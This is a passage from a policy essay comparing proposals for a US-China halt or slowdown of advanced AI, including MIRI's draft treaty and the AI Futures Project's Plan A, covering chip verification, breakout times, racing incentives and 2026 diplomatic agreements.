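The countries that control the chip supply could also demand that everyone stop developing advanced AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide ban, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary.

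Critics replied that no pause would really be worldwide, so less careful developers would take the lead. The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argued that people learn to control powerful models by working with them. She also expected chips to pile up during a pause, so progress would jump when the pause ended. Another researcher, Matthew Barnett, feared that a temporary pause would become permanent, and thought enforcing a permanent one would require something close to a world government. Two later plans are detailed enough to test these objections.

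### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at MIRI turned the demand for a ban into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. Companies could keep running the models they already have, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to improve one. Any permitted run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

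The United States and China would form an executive council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

Because training keeps requiring less computation, the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or undermine the checks. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but see no way to avoid it, partly because progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

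Non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

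These penalties might work against a small state. Against the two leading members they face the same problem as Baruch's punishments, which is that only a war can punish a great power. The council must also approve any surprise inspection, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory. Each government would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to catch the other cheating, and on the threat of resuming the race to deter it.

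### A slowdown until 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a plan that its forecasters recommend but do not predict. In their scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 without Plan A, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments that delays it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. Auditors from both countries would watch the factories that make AI chips and trace existing chips through customer records. The forecasters expect them to find 98.5 per cent of the chips. Owners would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where monitoring devices would show each side what the other is doing. These devices would take one or two years to develop.

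In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, governments first pause all new training and negotiate, then let training resume. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on capability. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described the principles in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and each country would regulate its own companies while others checked the results. The project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

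| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until researchers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades | Until about 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved |
| Political will | Both governments fear superintelligence enough to give up the race | A US president proposes a deal, and China prefers an enforced tie to losing |
| Trust | Little, since each government checks the other and has a veto | Little for counting chips, more for deciding together how fast to go |
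| Detection | Authorities find all sites above 1,000 chips in ten days and above 100 chips in 100 days | Auditors find 98.5% of chips, and a hidden project needs over a decade to succeed |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Each side disables or destroys the other's data centres |

The MIRI timetable is optimistic, because the draft itself is unsure whether investigators could find sites of 1,000 chips.

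### Would governments that could stop still race?

Both plans need leaders who take the danger seriously, but even such leaders may have reason to race. Suppose two governments each value winning the race at 20, losing it at −20, a catastrophe that kills everyone at −100, and a joint halt at 0. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence causes the catastrophe, whoever builds it. If its rival has stopped, a government that builds alone can expect 20 − 120*r*, which is better than a joint halt when *r* is below about 17 per cent. If its rival is building, it can expect −100*r* by joining the race with an even chance of winning, and −20 − 80*r* by staying out, so it does better to join unless catastrophe is certain.

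If the governments put the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone at 10 per cent, the figure Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would need a treaty with inspections and penalties. At 50 per cent they are in an assurance game, in which each wants to stop if the other does, so a treaty mainly has to reassure each that the other will stop. The race ends without a treaty only if they are sure that it would kill everyone.

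That last result depends on a second racer adding no danger. If joining the race raised the risk by a quarter because both sides cut corners, a government would stop alone once it put the original risk above about 44 per cent. The numbers are invented, but leaders with a wide range of beliefs about the risk could fear it enough to want a halt and still race without one.

### Would something better be possible?

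Another version of the redundancy objection is that governments able to enforce a halt could instead develop AI safely together. Plan A is roughly this better option, but it needs more cooperation than the MIRI draft. It uses similar checks on chips and also requires the two governments to keep agreeing on how fast to raise the ceiling.

The United States and China would also have to agree on economic growth. Astral Codex Ten points out that if their economies started equal, and the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A therefore restricts AI-driven growth to monitored zones. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal because it describes monitoring in detail but has no procedure for making decisions.

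Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead or how to divide the gains. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the terms preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would regard them as containment.

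A halt does not avoid this dispute, since Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. But it requires the two governments to settle fewer questions. They would have to agree on a limit and keep to it, but not decide every year how much more powerful AI should become or who should profit from it. Both could also stop training on the same day, which would avoid part of the sequence problem that troubled the Baruch Plan. Because a halt is simpler in these respects, governments could be capable of it even if they are not capable of sharing.

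The objection also assumes that rivalry is the only obstacle to building AI safely. If researchers do not know how to control a superintelligent system, a joint project between governments that trust each other completely could still lose control of it. Friendlier relations would remove the pressure to hurry, but the governments would still need to hold off building such a system until researchers learned how to control it.

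Scher and colleagues would use the halt to find a better option and move to it when researchers are ready. Their conditions for lifting the halt include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, broad agreement that the methods work, and a development project under global monitoring.

Researchers might not make enough progress during a halt. Belrose's point that they learn from working with advanced models is stronger if the models stay at the level of 2024 or 2025. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if only people did the research, which is why Plan A calls for first building systems as capable as the best human experts. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may be untrustworthy. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would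 have to control everyone who could run a copy, as well as everyone who could train a new one.

### Hold-outs and breakout

A halt is close to a weakest-link problem because a single builder of an uncontrollable system, anywhere, could harm everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These delays are large gains from partial implementation, but they are far shorter than the decades the MIRI draft might need.

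The last country to eliminate smallpox gained by doing so, but the last country outside an AI halt might hope to win the race unopposed. Members would have to stop that country, and their control of the chip supply would help. If only a few governments were tempted, the United States and China could press them to comply, as the superpowers did with some countries that sought nuclear weapons.

Breakout time is how long a government that breaks an agreement needs to build what the agreement was meant to prevent. If it is longer than the time other governments need to notice and respond, they can stop a breach before it does harm. The treaty can then survive some cheating, which makes it less like a weakest-link problem.

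Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second, as in the earlier table of hidden data centres. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need just over three years. A government could go much faster by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. At the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s. If they could all work on one training run, it would take about six days. If other governments needed 24 days to agree on a response and carry it out, no country could safely have more than about 480,000 such chips.

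The design of the treaty can lengthen the time a country would need to rebuild its capacity to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against dismantling them to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and would instead let the council limit how many new chips factories make each year. They also mention devices that would let each side permanently switch off the other's chips.

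Plan A has the opposite problem, because it lets companies build far more data centres during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal then collapsed, the race would resume at a much higher speed. This is the 2023 objection about chips piling up. With ten times as many chips, the six-day breakout would take 14 hours.

The forecasters propose letting each government disable the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its own in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. Forethought first questions whether governments could detect a breach quickly and reliably enough. Acting on a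 false alarm could destroy an enormous investment, so governments might hesitate when they needed to act quickly.

Secret projects look less dangerous in Plan A because they have much less computing power than the open ones. In the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of success and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China could gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. But China would also get that benefit by signing and complying, so the argument better explains why China might join than why it would cheat. To deter cheating, the agreement must be worth more to China than a small chance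 of winning outright.

### How long should a pause last?

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The fear that authoritarian states would win is a strong argument against an American pause longer than the American lead, but a weaker one against a treaty that binds China, provided verification works. AI's benefits are an argument against a long halt, but a much weaker one against Plan A, which predicts that its slowdown would bring faster economic growth than any country has ever had. Even if AI stayed at its present level, Kokotajlo expects it to transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

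The disagreement over safety is harder to settle because it concerns a method nobody has found yet. Amodei and Lifland also disagree on this, and Lifland expects the search for that method to take so many years that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

Barnett's fear of a permanent pause also applies to the MIRI draft, which has no end date. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to loosen the limits. Whichever government expected to lose a renewed race could veto the change even after researchers had solved the safety problem. An official whose job was to prevent catastrophe would also have little reason to declare the danger over. But either power could leave if willing to break the rules on surrendering its chips, so the halt would be permanent only if both governments kept wanting it.

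The AI Futures Project worries more that a halt would end too soon. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving is 60 per cent over ten years, 28 per cent over 25 and 8 per cent over 50. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, so agreements between rivals can survive for decades, but neither treaty had to hold back a technology that grew cheaper every year. A longer halt also gives hidden projects more time to succeed. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two, but would extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved.

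The best design depends on whether a permanent halt or the treaty's collapse is the greater risk. A treaty could guard against a permanent halt with an expiry date that the parties must vote to extend. But an expiry date makes collapse more likely, because each renewal gives a dissatisfied government an opportunity to leave. The New START treaty lapsed this way in 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

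The American and Chinese governments are far from either plan. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed to set up an AI safety channel alongside the new dialogue on AI risks (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel lets officials report incidents but does not limit what anyone may build.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to address the risks together and keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

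Trump and Xi did reach one understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

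By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the commitment looks shallow, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a war without him. It would also be very hard to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, because governments would have to open sensitive military equipment to inspection. Washington and Beijing were able to agree partly because they did not try to check compliance. Even so, the understanding extends a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

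The MIRI draft includes stages that governments might go through before a full halt. In the first, the two leaders would declare some uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they would open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential annual reports on their most dangerous systems and data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them. The two governments have completed parts of the first two stages and none of the third.

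Lifland favours an immediate American pause, which would skip these stages, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious. The missile talks offer some support for this, since the Soviet Union accepted a freeze after catching up, and a pause would let China catch up too. But his colleagues estimate that a pause would use up the American lead within about a year, and the first round of missile talks took two and a half years. If the AI talks took as long, Washington would have to resume development before they finished or let China pull ahead.

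Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. This needs less cooperation than a treaty, because each government enforces its own law and can relax it if the other does not follow. American rules would slow Chinese developers, who copy from American developers, even before Beijing responded. A matching Chinese rule would let both countries slow down for longer without changing who was ahead. However, each government would need a way to verify that the other was enforcing its rule, and neither yet lets in the other's inspectors.

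A first written agreement could require only notice of the largest training runs and a yearly list of the largest data centres, which each government could compare with its own satellite images. The agreement would not slow AI development, and a government could still secretly train a model at smaller sites. But each government would be less likely to mistake the other's large sites for preparations for a breakout, and inspectors would have a starting list if the governments later agreed on a limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
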